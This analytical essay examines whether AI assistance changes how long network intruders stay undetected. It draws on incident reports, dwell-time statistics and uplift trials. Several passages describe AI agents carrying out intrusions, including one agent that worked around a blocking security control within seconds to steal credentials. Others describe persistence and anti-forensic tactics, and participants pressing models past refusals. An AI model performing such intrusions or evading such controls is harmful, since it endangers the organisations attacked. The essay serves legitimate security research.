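The average fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2023, when models could do very little of the work of an intrusion, so AI can't explain all of the decline. But the largest fall came in 2025, and CrowdStrike links it to AI. That is plausible, but the average includes both intruders who used AI and intruders who didn't, so it can't show how much of the fall AI caused.

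Breakout time also covers only one early step. An intruder could break out in 27 seconds and then stay for a year, and some never break out at all. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that tricks employees over the phone into giving it access to their accounts. In one case the group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. It didn't need to move to another machine, because the account already gave it access to the online services that held the data. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure.

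Other companies time different parts of an intrusion. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) reports that the fastest intrusions went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, and attributes the speed to AI. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* specifies that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, and that the equivalent figure a year earlier was 285 minutes. The other three-quarters may have sped up much less.

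Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from the year to October 2025. The median intruder took 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the system that controls accounts and permissions in many corporate networks, which was 70% faster than the year before. Sophos' responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in these cases, a deepfake video that the recipient promptly reported. Sophos accepts that AI use is often nearly impossible to prove, so there may well have been more, but the figures only weakly support the idea that AI caused the speed-up.

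### How much of the speed comes from AI

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand their access to a second group, which carries out the theft or ransomware attack. Mandiant found that the median time between first access and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is the most dramatic change in the 2025 data, but AI probably had little to do with it.

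In the past, the first group often sold its access on an underground market, which took time. Mandiant now sees more groups working together directly. The first group installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection, so the second group has access almost immediately. AI may have helped, but prior arrangement is enough to explain the 22 seconds.

The second group may also wait before using the access, even after a fast hand-off. Mandiant notes that access prepared in this way lets the second group act on its own timeline. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, and working faster doesn't shorten the wait for those hours to end.

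Better evidence that AI speeds up intrusions comes from cases in which investigators could see a model doing the work. Anthropic describes several intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One breach of a business software company took hours from first access to bulk theft. In another, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token, which works much like a password, to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In a third, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

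These timings have no comparison group. Intruders with a working credential can be quick anyway, as the group that needed under five minutes shows. But an operation across 40 organisations involves a lot of repetitive work in unfamiliar systems, and one or two people probably could not have done it by hand in a day and a half.

Reports from the second half of 2026 also describe faster intrusions. Palo Alto's investigators described a break-in at a large organisation that AI agents helped an intruder complete in under 10 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*). They thought the same work would previously have taken weeks. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 agentic adversaries in 30 days. Microsoft has warned that AI has cut the time attackers need after getting in to minutes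 (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

Columbus describes a CrowdStrike case in which a security control blocked an AI agent inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation. The agent tried a different approach 29 seconds later and, within another 17 minutes, had obtained credentials from one of the network's most sensitive servers. A person might have needed that long just to work out what had gone wrong. CrowdStrike could follow the agent because the attacker had left the software that ran it exposed on the internet, as had the attackers in the company's three other cases. Its evidence therefore comes from fairly careless intruders, who may also be the least interested in a long, quiet stay.

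### Where intruders stay longest

The longest stays in recent reports have more to do with where intruders hide than with how quickly they work. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports an average stay of 393 days for intrusions using the BRICKSTORM backdoor and links them to suspected Chinese espionage groups. The victims included law firms, technology companies and software providers.

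The intruders put the backdoor on network devices and virtualisation servers that cannot run endpoint detection software. Organisations often leave such devices out of their inventories, and many do not monitor them or copy their logs to a central store. On an unmonitored device, the chance that defenders notice any one action (p in the earlier calculation) is close to zero. Kutscher adds that intruders can read data and passwords passing through some of these devices, so they can gather intelligence without moving deeper into the network. This also keeps the number of actions small.

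Expired logs also make such a stay harder to end, because a security team that can't trace what the intruder touched may remove the malware it has found and still leave a way back in. Some organisations keep logs for less than the standard 90 days. Sophos found firewalls that by default kept logs for only seven days, and in some cases for 24 hours.

The BRICKSTORM intruders also planned for being discovered. According to Yoder and colleagues, they typically kept two or more other compromised devices in reserve. At one victim, they installed a new copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months away. This took patience and a good understanding of how investigators work, and working faster would have helped little.

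The dates also make it unlikely that AI explains these stays. Mandiant responded to the intrusions between March and September 2025, so a stay of average length would have begun between February and August 2024. In February 2024, OpenAI reported that state-linked hackers were using its models to translate documents and find coding errors.

Future stays could be longer, however. Anthropic reports that the Chinese-speaking group whose members included two undergraduates used AI to search for unknown flaws in network devices. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some may be useless, but if working flaws become easy to find, many more intruders could reach the devices where BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for so long. If an intruder moves from a monitored laptop to an unmonitored firewall, D could rise from days to months even if the intruder gets no better at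 hiding. This is probably the most serious problem for the view, because faster AI-assisted research would itself lead to longer stays.

### Whether a faster intruder leaves sooner

The formula for length of stay assumes that intruders leave when they have what they came for. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates didn't always do so. Anthropic calls them "smash-and-grab opportunists", but also reports that they created new credentials and other lasting access so they could get back in after a victim replaced the stolen ones. Intruders who took control of a cloud environment in three hours then collected data from one internal system after another. For about three weeks, an attacker also used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations.

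Criminals have good reasons to keep access they no longer need, since they can sell it or use it to reach the victim's customers. If AI makes access easier to set up and maintain, more of them may keep it. Even criminals who care mostly about speed can therefore finish a theft in a few hours and still keep lasting access to the network.

The amount of work isn't fixed either, since a gang that saves an hour on one task can spend it stealing more data. Huntress (2026), a security company that mainly protects smaller organisations, found that ransomware gangs' average "time-to-ransom" rose from 17 to 20 hours. The increase is small, but the view predicts a decrease. Huntress attributes the rise to gangs taking more care to avoid detection and spending more time finding and copying valuable data.

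Sophos' figures also fit poorly with a simple version of this view. Intruders went after Active Directory much sooner than in the previous year, but the time from that point until detection rose by 16%. They apparently moved faster at the start and then had longer to use what they had reached.

Victims may be worse off even when intrusions get shorter. Suppose a thief needs 12 days to finish a theft, but the defenders would remove them after eight. If AI cuts the work to two days, the thief takes everything and leaves six days before they would have been removed. Computer Weekly (2023) noted that the fall in dwell times at the time could reflect more efficient attackers as well as better detection.

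In Sophos' cases, data theft typically came about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before detection. A model that saved an intruder half a day would have made little difference to the length of most of these stays, but it would have given the intruder much more time to get away with the data. Defenders could have prevented some of the thefts by acting a few hours faster, but AI-assisted intruders would take away that chance.

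Some intruders can also steal faster while others stay longer or become more numerous. The insiders whom Kutscher groups with the spies include North Korean IT workers, who keep their access for as long as they keep the job. CrowdStrike reports that a North Korean group used AI-generated personas to expand its insider operations. Each insider might stay no longer than before, but there would be more of them. If AI also helped thieves finish in hours, the average stay across all intruders could remain the same while both groups did more damage.

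## Whether dwell-time statistics show an effect of AI

The three views imply different trends in dwell time. If models add little to public tradecraft, dwell time should continue much as before. If they relieve a shortage of skilled labour, it should probably rise, although intruders who replace discovered tools faster could keep their access longer without any change in dwell time. If models mainly make intruders faster, dwell time should fall, at least among criminals. Several companies publish dwell-time figures every year, but we can't yet use them to tell which view is right, because changes in the kinds of cases investigators see can shift the figures more than a fairly large effect of AI would.

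### Mandiant's median since 2014

Mandiant has published a global median dwell time for longer than most other firms. It calculates each year's figure from the intrusions it investigated that year.

| Year | Median dwell time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 205 days | – |
| 2015 | 146 days | −29% |
| 2016 | 99 days | −32% |
| 2017 | 101 days | +2% |
| 2018 | 78 days | −23% |
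| 2019 | 56 days | −28% |
| 2020 | 24 days | −57% |
| 2021 | 21 days | −13% |
| 2022 | 16 days | −24% |
| 2023 | 10 days | −38% |
| 2024 | 11 days | +10% |
| 2025 | 14 days | +27% |

*A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (Bruneau, 2016) quotes the figure for 2015, and ITWeb has those for 2016 and 2017. SoS-VO's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* covers 2014 and 2018 to 2021, and SecurityWeek covers 2022 and 2023. Some of the earlier reporting years ran from October to September.

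The median dwell time fell by 93% between 2015 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly all of that fall happened before intruders had useful models, and the median fell again in 2023, the first full year in which they had them. The rise in 2025 is the largest in the table as a percentage, but it is only three days. Factors other than AI can clearly cause a change of that size, since the median moved by at least three days in eight of the ten previous years.

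Even in 2023, when the median dwell time was ten days, a typical intruder still had enough time to do damage. SecurityWeek notes that Mandiant's red teams usually reach their objectives in five to seven days.

### Why the median rose in 2025

Mandiant has published two explanations for the rise from 11 to 14 days, the first of which is a change in the mix of cases. It writes that the shift "likely reflects the quantity" of espionage and North Korean IT worker incidents, both of which had a median of 122 days. The IT workers get jobs under false identities. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in several cases they went unnoticed for more than a year. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

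The second explanation comes from Kutscher, who writes that the rise probably reflects "growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". Average dwell time can rise because a larger share of intrusions are of a kind that lasts longer, or because the same kind of intrusion now lasts longer. Kutscher's explanation is of the latter type, and only that type leaves much room for AI to have helped intruders hide, but Kutscher doesn't attribute the rise to AI.

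An example with invented numbers shows how a change in the mix of intruders can raise the median by itself. Suppose criminals' stays are spread evenly between 0 and 20 days, so their median is 10, and every spy stays for 122 days. Only the number of spies per 100 intrusions changes from year to year.

| Criminals | Spies | Criminals' median | Spies' median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
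| 92 | 8 | 10 days | 122 days | 10.9 days |
| 84 | 16 | 10 days | 122 days | 11.9 days |
| 72 | 28 | 10 days | 122 days | 13.9 days |

The overall median is the length of stay by which half of the 100 intrusions are over. With 92 criminals, 4.6 of them finish each day, so the fiftieth finishes after 10.9 days. With 72, only 3.6 finish each day, so the fiftieth finishes after 13.9 days. The overall median rises by three days even though nobody stays longer than before.

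In this example, doubling the spies from 8 to 16 explains only one day of the three-day rise. That doesn't refute Mandiant's first explanation. Its 8% and 16% are shares of groups, not of intrusions, and a single group can be behind many intrusions. The North Korean cases also add long stays. And if more of the criminals' stays lasted several weeks, a smaller increase in spies could explain all three days. But some of the rise could still be real.

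Mandiant's distribution of cases fits both explanations. Slightly fewer intrusions ended within a week than in 2024, and more lasted between a week and six months. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant attributes this to groups that use only the tools already in a victim's network, imitate administrators and remove forensic traces. A model could help with all of that, but skilled groups did it long before AI models were available. Comparing the 122-day medians with the 2024 medians for the same two categories would help tell the explanations apart. If spies also stayed for about 122 days in 2024, the mix of cases explains most of the rise.

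### Who raised the alarm

Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. They also found it slightly sooner, after about nine days according to Help Net Security, compared with the ten days Google Cloud gives for 2024. Both figures should have got worse if AI had made most intruders much harder to see, so the improvement is some evidence that it has not.

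The evidence isn't conclusive, because the dwell time for internally detected intrusions leaves out the intruders that the victim's own staff miss. Those cases go into a separate group if someone else reports them, and otherwise never come to light. The internal figure could therefore stay low even if a minority of intruders became better at hiding.

It's harder to tell whether dwell time rose for intrusions that victims learned about from someone else. Help Net Security gives a median of 25 days for external notification in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. But Google Cloud gives two figures for 2024, 26 days when an outside party told the victim and 5 days when the attackers did. The 11 is probably the median for both kinds together. If the 25 also covers both, these intrusions lasted much longer in 2025. If it leaves out the attackers' own notices, it should be compared with the 26, and the median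 barely changed.

In the first case, more espionage might explain the increase, or spies might have become better at hiding, with or without AI. Fewer ransom notes wouldn't explain it, since attackers notified the victim in about 14% of intrusions in both years.

### Why other companies' figures differ

Sophos reports a median dwell time of three days for November 2024 to October 2025, less than a quarter of Mandiant's median for a largely overlapping period. This difference doesn't mean that Sophos catches the same intruders four times as fast.

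Sophos and Mandiant have different clients. In Sophos' data, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees and more than half had 250 or fewer. Such organisations probably attract fewer spies than the ministries, technology companies and defence contractors that seek Mandiant's help. About 69% of Sophos' cases come from its managed detection service, whose staff already monitor the client's network, and the median dwell time in those cases was two days. In the rest, which Sophos' incident responders investigated, the median was five days, or six without ransomware cases.

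A year earlier, Sophos's median dwell time fell from four days to two when it first added the managed-detection cases. SecurityBrief UK reports that this change in the mix of cases caused the drop, so the lower median is not evidence that defenders had become twice as fast.

Looking at one kind of case avoids some of this problem. The median dwell time in Sophos' incident-response cases fell by 29%, from about seven days to five, while Mandiant's overall median rose by 27%. If AI had generally lengthened stays, both should have risen. Sophos thinks that attackers and defenders have both sped up, and that attackers are probably already moving as fast as they can. It also suggests that pressure to move quickly may make attackers noisier. This is consistent with models making intrusions faster, but Sophos found hardly any verified use of AI in these cases.

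IBM's yearly study of the cost of data breaches has far higher figures. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average of 247 days, with 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. Only the 183-day figure is comparable with dwell time, but it is a mean, which a few very long cases can greatly increase. If nine organisations discover a breach after 10 days and the tenth takes 1,740 days, the mean is 183 days and the median is 10.

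Stays that long do occur. One of two Google threat specialists interviewed by SiliconANGLE (2024) described a "weird spike" of cases lasting between six months and more than five years, which persisted while typical dwell times fell. Such cases barely affect a median. IBM's sample is also different, because it consists of 602 organisations that suffered data breaches, and the figures come from interviews. It presumably excludes intruders whom defenders removed before any data was lost.

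### Figures published since the summer of 2026

IBM's study is the most relevant of the newer publications because it covers AI-driven attacks. Organisations attributed one in four malicious breaches to such attacks, 56% more than the year before. According to Alston Privacy (2026), the breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026, so they predate the stronger hacking models of April 2026.

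IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes AI as speeding up attacks and leaving defenders less time to respond. But ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the average time to identify and contain a breach rose by six days. Both can be true, because an intruder can copy a database in an hour and the victim may not find out for half a year.

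IBM reports that AI-driven breaches cost about $1 million more each, but it doesn't report their time to detection separately. That figure would be more useful here than the overall average, though it would still need care. Nearly half of the AI-driven attacks involved deepfake impersonation, which may get an intruder into a network but does little to keep them there. The victims also had to judge for themselves whether the attacker had used AI, which is often impossible to tell from a well-written email.

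Defenders' use of AI makes average dwell time even harder to interpret. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those that didn't. Some of that gap may be because better-run organisations buy more of these tools. But the gap is more than ten times the six-day change in average dwell time, so even modest changes among defenders could hide an effect of attackers' use of AI or be mistaken for one.

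Most of the other new publications are about speed, like the Microsoft warning that Coker reported. But attackers' use of agents has clearly grown. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike's count of intrusions by AI agents since July was already triple its total for the first six months of 2026. Mandiant's dwell-time data end in December 2025 and Sophos' end in October 2025, so both predate most of this activity. Mandiant reports annually and should publish its 2026 figures in 2027.

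The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, has published timings for an attack it suffered. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take control of its ticketing system. The institute says that AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. It detected them in 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain the attack.

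A dwell-time series would count this intrusion as about 1% of a day, because nearly all of it came after detection. The attackers may have kept some access for more than a day, since the volunteers had to gather in person before they could finish their response. The quick detection fits the British agency's observation that current agents are noisy, though a single case with no comparison is weak evidence about agents in general.

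### What else distorts dwell time

Dwell-time statistics cover only intrusions that somebody discovers. If AI made a tenth of intruders impossible to find, those intruders would be missing from the statistics, and the median for the rest might not change. A steady median is therefore possible whether AI hides some intruders completely or doesn't help them hide at all.

For the same reason, better detection can raise measured dwell time. Mandiant's median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose to 175 days in 2017. Stuart McKenzie, then a vice president at Mandiant, said investigators had found a growing number of old intrusions that had been active for several hundred days (Bisson, 2018). Finding them was good news, but "it increases the dwell time statistic".

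Long stays also take a long time to appear in dwell-time statistics. An intruder who broke in on 1 July 2025 and stayed for 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, would not be discovered until 29 July 2026. Mandiant's figures for 2025 therefore can't include any year-long stay that began with the help of a 2025 model. If AI mainly helps the most patient intruders, its effect would appear in the statistics later than most others.

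Ransomware distorts the figures in the opposite direction, because dwell time stops counting when a ransom note reveals the intrusion. CISO MAG reports that Mandiant attributed the steepest fall in its series, from 56 days to 24, partly to better detection and partly to a surge in ransomware and other extortion. Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. If ransomware attacks become less common, dwell time will rise even if intruders get no better at hiding.

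The start date of an intrusion is also uncertain, because investigators date it from the earliest evidence they can find. Missing logs were the second most common problem Sophos recorded under its general findings. An intruder who erases the first month's traces can appear to have arrived a month later than they did, so AI help with anti-forensics could make recorded dwell times shorter than the actual stays.

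### How large an effect would have to be

Even with perfect records, a median for all intruders would be bad at revealing what AI does for some of them. Suppose that defenders have the same chance, p, of detecting an intruder on each day. The share of intruders still undetected after t days is then approximately e^(−pt). Half of them remain when e^(−pt) = ½, which gives:

Median dwell time = ln 2 ÷ p ≈ 0.693 ÷ p

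A median of 14 days corresponds to a daily chance of about 5%. Now suppose that a tenth of intruders use AI, and that it halves their daily chance of detection, which doubles their median stay to 28 days. For a hacking tool this would be a large effect. The overall median is the value of t that solves:

0.9 × e^(−0.0495t) + 0.1 × e^(−0.02475t) = 0.5

After 14 days, 50% of the ordinary intruders and 71% of the AI users are still inside, which is 52% of all intruders. That share falls to half in less than another day, so the overall median is about 14.9 days. The increase of 0.9 days is less than a third of the change in the median from 2024 to 2025.

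| Share of intruders using AI | Overall median if AI doubles their stay |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 days |
| 10% | 14.9 days |
| 25% | 16.4 days |
| 50% | 19.4 days |
| All | 28.0 days |

Even if AI let that tenth of intruders stay undetected for ten years, the overall median dwell time would still be only about 16.4 days.

An increase of 0.9 days could also easily be chance. In a sample of 661 cases, the number in Sophos' report, random variation would typically shift a 14-day median by about 0.8 days in either direction. The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but a change in the mix of cases can add several days by itself.

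Assuming a constant daily chance of detection is too simple. Intruders may be easiest to notice while they are still exploring, so those who go undetected for the first weeks may become harder to find. A more realistic pattern would change the exact figures, but a minority of intruders would still have little influence on the median dwell time.

Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right share. Sophos required proof and verified one case, while IBM's respondents blamed AI for a quarter of malicious breaches, a figure that included suspected deepfakes and phishing. Rapid7, which sells security monitoring, reports in *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* that attackers are adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology would allow. That suggests a low share for agents, but we can infer little from it about intruders who only ask a chatbot for advice.

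For AI to explain the whole rise in Mandiant's median dwell time from 11 days in 2024, about 38% of intruders would have had to start using AI, and each of them would have had to double their expected stay. That seems implausible for 2025, since Mandiant judged that AI was not the direct cause of that year's breaches. A change in the mix of cases is a simpler explanation.

### What the figures rule out, and which data would help

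The statistics show that, net of improvements in defence, AI had not made the typical discovered intrusion dramatically longer by the end of 2025. If AI had doubled every intruder's stay and nothing else had changed, Mandiant's median would have risen from 11 days to 22. It rose to 14, and the median in Sophos' incident-response cases fell. The figures don't rule out a large benefit to a minority of intruders, or a large benefit that better defence cancelled out. They also don't cover the period since agents became common among attackers in the second half of 2026.

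A record of individual intrusions would help fill these gaps, whereas another few years of medians wouldn't do much. The record would need to include the dates each intrusion began, was detected and ended, and what investigators know about the intruder's use of AI. It would also have to list "no sign of AI" separately from "did not use AI", so that unrecognised AI users don't end up in the comparison group.

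The comparison would also have to be between similar intruders. Those who use AI may be more skilled than average, or may attack more small firms that nobody monitors, and either could lengthen their stays even if AI made no difference. A fair comparison would match a criminal who used an agent with one who didn't, in networks of similar size with similar monitoring. Following one group before and after it adopted AI might be even better, provided that the defences it faced hadn't changed much.

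If a tenth of the intruders used AI, about 180 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of their stay at the standard 5% significance level, by the usual formula for comparing survival times. Sophos already has more than three times that many. Detecting a 25% increase would take about 1,750 cases, so several companies would probably have to pool their records.

The harder problem is that incident responders and model providers each hold only part of the necessary data. Incident responders know when an intruder arrived and left, but often can't see whether a chatbot gave advice. Model providers can see the requests, but often don't know how long the intruder stayed. Matching the two sets of records, with the victims' names removed, would give the first direct comparison of dwell times with and without AI assistance. It would still miss undetected intruders. To estimate their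 number, investigators would have to search a random sample of networks, including those whose owners have no reason to suspect an intrusion.

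## Whether model advice helps people in controlled trials

In a controlled trial, the organisers decide who gets a model and can watch the whole attack, so they don't need to match incident responders' records with model providers' records. Researchers have run a few such studies with people on test systems, though not all were randomised, and hacking competitions have provided looser comparisons. Most found small or uncertain gains from model advice, and none measured how long anyone stayed undetected.

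### The RAND trial

The most useful of these trials is one that Aguirre and colleagues ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges and let half the participants use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so the researchers recruited novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

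The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

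If about 78 people with AI attempted one of the harder chains and none of them finished it, the true success rate for people like them would very probably be below 4%. The failures on these chains show that the chatbots of 2025 didn't turn ordinary people into competent attackers within a working day, although an agent later solved the same challenges. The chatbots may still have helped people get further along a hard chain, which a count of finishers would miss.

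Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and they are harder to interpret than completion rates because the people who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it, even though random assignment made the full groups similar at the start. Suppose ten novices without AI finish in four hours each. With AI, ten similar novices finish in two hours each, and seven who would otherwise have failed finish in six. The average with AI is then about 3.6 hours, so AI appears to make novices only 1.1 times as fast, even though it halved the time of those who would have finished anyway. RAND's speed figures could be too low for this reason, or too high if slow participants gave up more often with AI.

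AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. Keeping access to a network comes later in an intrusion, so this kind of help could bring more beginners into networks without making them better at staying there. But few people got far enough along the harder chains to show whether AI helped with later steps.

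Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40%, or about 16 people, needed at least three follow-ups and lost a noticeable amount of time. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards on, and they might have helped more without them.

### Whether 18 points could be chance

An 18-point gain sounds large, but it is uncertain in a trial of this size. An even split of 157 people between two skill levels, with and without AI, would give about 40 people per group. Assume that 40% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain and 58% of those with AI did. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance from one such trial to the next, is:

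Standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 40 + 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from −4 to 40 points, so the result is compatible both with AI doubling the novices' success rate and with AI making no difference. If the same gain had started from a lower success rate, with 10% finishing without AI and 28% with it, the interval would run from about 1 to 35 points and the result would just reach significance.

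If AI really helped novices by 18 points, a trial with 40 people per group and the first pair of success rates would produce a significant result only about 37% of the time. Reaching the usual 80% would take roughly 117 people per group, or about 470 across both skill levels. Detecting the technical participants' 5-point gain would take about 1,500 people per group.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is weaker still. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled most. The two gains differ by 13 points, but with 40 people per group the margin of error on that difference would be about 31 points either way, so AI could easily have helped novices and technical participants equally. The 18-point gain for novices, which was statistically insignificant, is poor evidence either that advice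 helps them or that it doesn't.

### Smaller studies of novices

Meta ran an earlier study with similar results. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) asked 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, to spend an hour on a hacking challenge without a chatbot, then an hour on a different one with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of an attack and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was significant. No novice completed every phase in either hour.

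Everyone in Meta's study worked without the model first, so the novices may have improved because they had already practiced for an hour. RAND avoided this problem by assigning people at random. Meta also let the model attack a test machine on its own and reported that it showed no capability for maintaining access, but the model never gained access because every attempt to exploit a flaw failed.

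*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found somewhat clearer gains. In 101 attempts at eight tasks covering five ATT&CK tactics, 38 novices got an average of 0.88 steps further with code from mid-2025 models than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps picks up smaller gains than RAND's count of finished chains. The two results are consistent if AI helps novices get a little further but not finish the chain.

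But the 101 attempts came from only eight tasks, and the gain was not significant when the researchers combined the results task by task. In that analysis, a randomly chosen person with AI-written code had a 59% chance of doing better than one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. People with the code did better in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

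Weaker participants seemed to gain the most, as in RAND's trial. Those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain could be luck, because people who happen to do badly in one setting tend to do better in the next, even without help.

### The NeuroGrid competition

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, compared far more people in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour CTF it held in November 2025. Of the teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges, 120 used AI agents under human supervision and 958 worked without AI. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. The gap was smaller among teams that solved at least one challenge. According to the report, AI teams in that group solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

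The ratio falls mainly because the second comparison leaves out teams that solved nothing. These made up 54% of the human-only teams but 28% of the AI teams, and leaving them out would by itself lower the ratio from 3.2 to about 2.0. Many of these teams may have looked at one challenge and lost interest. Teams that took the trouble to connect an agent were probably more committed from the start, and perhaps more skilled. Because teams chose whether to use AI, the results can't separate the effect of AI from existing differences between the teams that used it and those that didn't.

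Comparing only high-ranked teams excludes many of the casual entrants. In that comparison, the AI teams have a smaller advantage in solving challenges but a larger advantage in speed.

| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

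IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes "weaker outcomes" for less-skilled teams. That is true of speed, but the AI advantage in solving challenges was largest when the comparison included the weakest teams. Hack The Box, which sells training and recommends more of it, calls the beginners' gain a "productivity illusion" because people without security knowledge can't check what the AI produces. That may be right, but the competition counted solved challenges and didn't test what participants understood.

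The figures for the best teams may come from a small sample. If Hack The Box ranked AI and human-only teams separately, its top 5% of AI teams contained only six. The speed figures have the same weakness as RAND's because they include only teams that solved the challenge in question. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, also reports that AI teams were faster but the top human team solved more challenges.

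### What people do with the advice

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied how competitors used a chatbot during a 24-hour university capture-the-flag competition. Of the 95 competitors, 41 took part in the study, and 38 of them exchanged 2,299 messages with the chatbot, which ran on Claude models. Most had expected to work with it by trial and error, but they most often gave it the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this".

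Success in delegating tasks to the assistant depended largely on the user. People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to it, compared with 27% for people with less. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the assistant the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, and succeeded only 13% of the time. The highest scorers knew both security and AI. They told the assistant what they had already found and what they suspected, which kept it from pursuing a bad idea for too long.

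Experience with AI could partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. In a study by Tang and colleagues, 91% of people with AI experience but little security knowledge solved several challenges, while 85% of people with neither solved at most one. However, the study measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so the result partly shows that people who had solved such challenges before could solve them again. The study also had no group without AI, so it can explain why some people get more from a chatbot than others but can't show how much anyone gained.

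One competitor with no security experience did well by asking the assistant to explain things, then using the answers to give it better tasks. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single student who was new to hacking and found that an AI agent made it easier to start. But the student had about six years' experience with computer systems, Meta's novices also had technical backgrounds, and most of the competitors in Tang and colleagues' study were computer science or cybersecurity students. The novices in these studies often knew a good deal about computers, so the results may not apply to criminals who don't.

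People also limited what the models could do. Tang and colleagues ran agents on the same challenges with the same models, and the best agent scored enough in about four hours to come second in the competition. Its developers then helped it solve two of the five challenges it had failed, which would have put it first. That help makes the first-place ranking an unfair comparison, but the original second place is good evidence that a person typing questions into a chatbot can get much less out of a model than it is capable of.

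### Why a CTF is weak evidence about persistence

Nobody defends the target in these competitions. Competitors can repeat an action many times, crash a service or leave traces without losing points, and many competitions use speed to break ties. Competitors therefore have an incentive to act in ways that could get an intruder caught.

In the chat records from the university competition, people typically returned with the output 23 seconds after the assistant suggested a command or some code, and they rejected less than 1% of these suggestions. Trusting the assistant this much is sensible in a CTF, where a bad command wastes a few seconds, but on a monitored network a bad command could lose the intruder their access. A beginner who carries out each suggestion without understanding it might be noticed sooner than one who works slowly from public guides, so the assistant could even reduce the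 time a beginner stays undetected.

CTFs could also understate how much a chatbot would help an intruder stay in a network. Some of the most useful advice for that is about which actions would attract attention. A chatbot might give a beginner this kind of warning, but CTF competitors have no reason to ask for it because nobody is watching them.

A CTF task also ends when the competitor finds the hidden string, so it can't test whether access would survive a restart or a password change. Forensics challenges, in which competitors reconstruct events from traces, may be the closest competitions come to testing anti-forensics. In NeuroGrid, AI teams had their smallest advantage in forensics, at 1.7 times the human-only solve rate. In the university competition, agents solved forensics challenges about 10 percentage points more often than the human teams. We can't infer from either result whether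 AI would help someone remove traces from a network while investigators were looking for them.

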